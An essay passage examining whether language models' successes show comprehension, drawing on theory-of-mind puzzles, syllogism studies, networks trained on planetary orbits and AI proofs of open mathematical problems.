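Psychologists use stories about mistakes to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one, somebody finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A child who understands beliefs will say the person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, could answer such questions. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that they expected chocolate.

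Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study by Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues, in which many of these mistakes disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag allows people to see. Although this looks like a clear case of matching a familiar story without following it, the models often had trouble with what people can see through a transparent bag rather than with what people believe. That is still a failure of comprehension, though a different one from the failure Ullman suggested.

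Another example is the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If we change it to two kilograms of feathers, a model that has memorised "they weigh the same" will get it wrong. Millière and Buckner, writing in 2026, say that models that solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on such variations, but the study they cite is from 2023.

People make similar mistakes. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, which also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer. If sensitivity to a problem's content showed that a system doesn't reason at all, it would show the same about people. But this sensitivity does mean that GPT-3.5's success on the original stories was poor evidence of a general ability.

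These failures are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, but testing those models on the same puzzles wouldn't settle much either. Ullman published the transparent-bag puzzle in 2023, so newer models' training data probably includes discussion of it. A fair test needs unpublished variations, and a model that passes one set may still fail another.

### Knowing the rule and misapplying it

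A person who can explain a rule can usually follow it. A teacher who hears a pupil explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem will expect the pupil to recognise one. A chatbot could take the explanation from a textbook and then complete an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a chatbot than in a pupil, and a test made up mostly of definitions will overestimate what the chatbot can do.

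Studies of how networks work internally help explain how a model can have a rule and fail to use it. Researchers trained one network to work out the values of variables in short programs, where *a* might equal *b*, *b* might equal *c*, and *c* might equal 7. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents. Later it developed a method for following the chain that worked for any variables. This refutes the claim that such networks can learn only content-specific links.

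Millière and Buckner describe evidence that a language model trained on ordinary text can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, such as "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C". But when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, other parts of the network can override the mechanism. The model therefore has an ability that goes beyond pattern matching, but it doesn't use that ability as reliably as a logician would.

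### Good predictions without the law

Perhaps the strongest evidence that success does not imply comprehension comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had discovered that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

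1. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.
2. They gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should find this easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance: *F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>.
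3. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's predictions.

The formulas made no sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include distance. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different wrong law each time. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in every sample, so the task was possible.

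This result rules out the argument that nothing could predict so well without grasping what lies behind the data. But it doesn't show that the network had learned nothing systematic. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the first team had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001, and it had only partly done so.

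Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, probes could recover the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and probes could recover the force with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.999. The network with the longer history had learned Kepler's method, which fits an ellipse to the orbit, while the one with the shorter history had learned Newton's, which calculates the force. Kepler's method also made the more accurate predictions.

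Kepler presumably understood something about the planets, but his ellipses could not explain anything else. If comprehension includes applying knowledge to new problems, researchers have to test for it with problems other than orbits, as Vafa and colleagues did.

The two teams trained their networks only on orbits, whereas a chatbot of late 2026 was trained on text that states Newton's law many times, and it can write a program that applies the law. The networks' results show that accurate prediction alone would not prove that such a chatbot had found a law, but they don't show that it can't use Newton's.

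### Proofs of open problems

In 2025, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. By September 2026 they could "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", according to a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published the declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

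An open problem has no published solution for a model to copy. A proof must be right at every step, so plausible wording isn't enough. It must also apply the same definitions correctly throughout, which a model that could only recite them couldn't do. Proofs of open problems are therefore better evidence than any quiz that language models do more than retrieve or imitate what they have read. A sceptic can still object that the models recombine known methods and search through very many possibilities, but mathematicians do this too. If "pattern matching" includes discovering new proofs, then calling something pattern matching doesn't imply that it falls short of reasoning.

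Mathematics, however, is a special case because developers can check a proof exactly, unlike an interpretation of Henry James, and reward a model for getting it right. Success with proofs therefore doesn't show that a model will follow a story about a transparent bag.

The Fields medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but they worried that companies use these problems to measure their models. According to Liu Jia (2026), in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, a report for the Chinese news site Yicai, they described solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the main goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem has usually meant that someone found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. The medallists feared that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts could damage this process, and they thought even correct new ideas from AI would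 need mathematicians to develop them.

Their declaration is about whether people will understand mathematics and doesn't argue that machines can't, but its point about proxies also applies to machines. A difficult new proof has been good evidence of understanding because the people who found such proofs nearly always understood them. Whether the same is true of machines is in dispute, and a proof alone can't settle it. Researchers would have to find out how the model arrived at the proof, or whether it can use the same idea elsewhere.

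Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. His examples include the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades, fills thousands of pages, and is more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what AI produces in the same way. This fits Hayles's view that it is a mistake to look for knowledge only inside one person. However, each part of the classification proof had at least one author who understood it.

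Mathematics poses less of a challenge to Searle's argument than almost any other subject. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a computer can then check every line by the shapes of the symbols alone. If the man in the room followed a good enough program, he could produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture without knowing what it was about.
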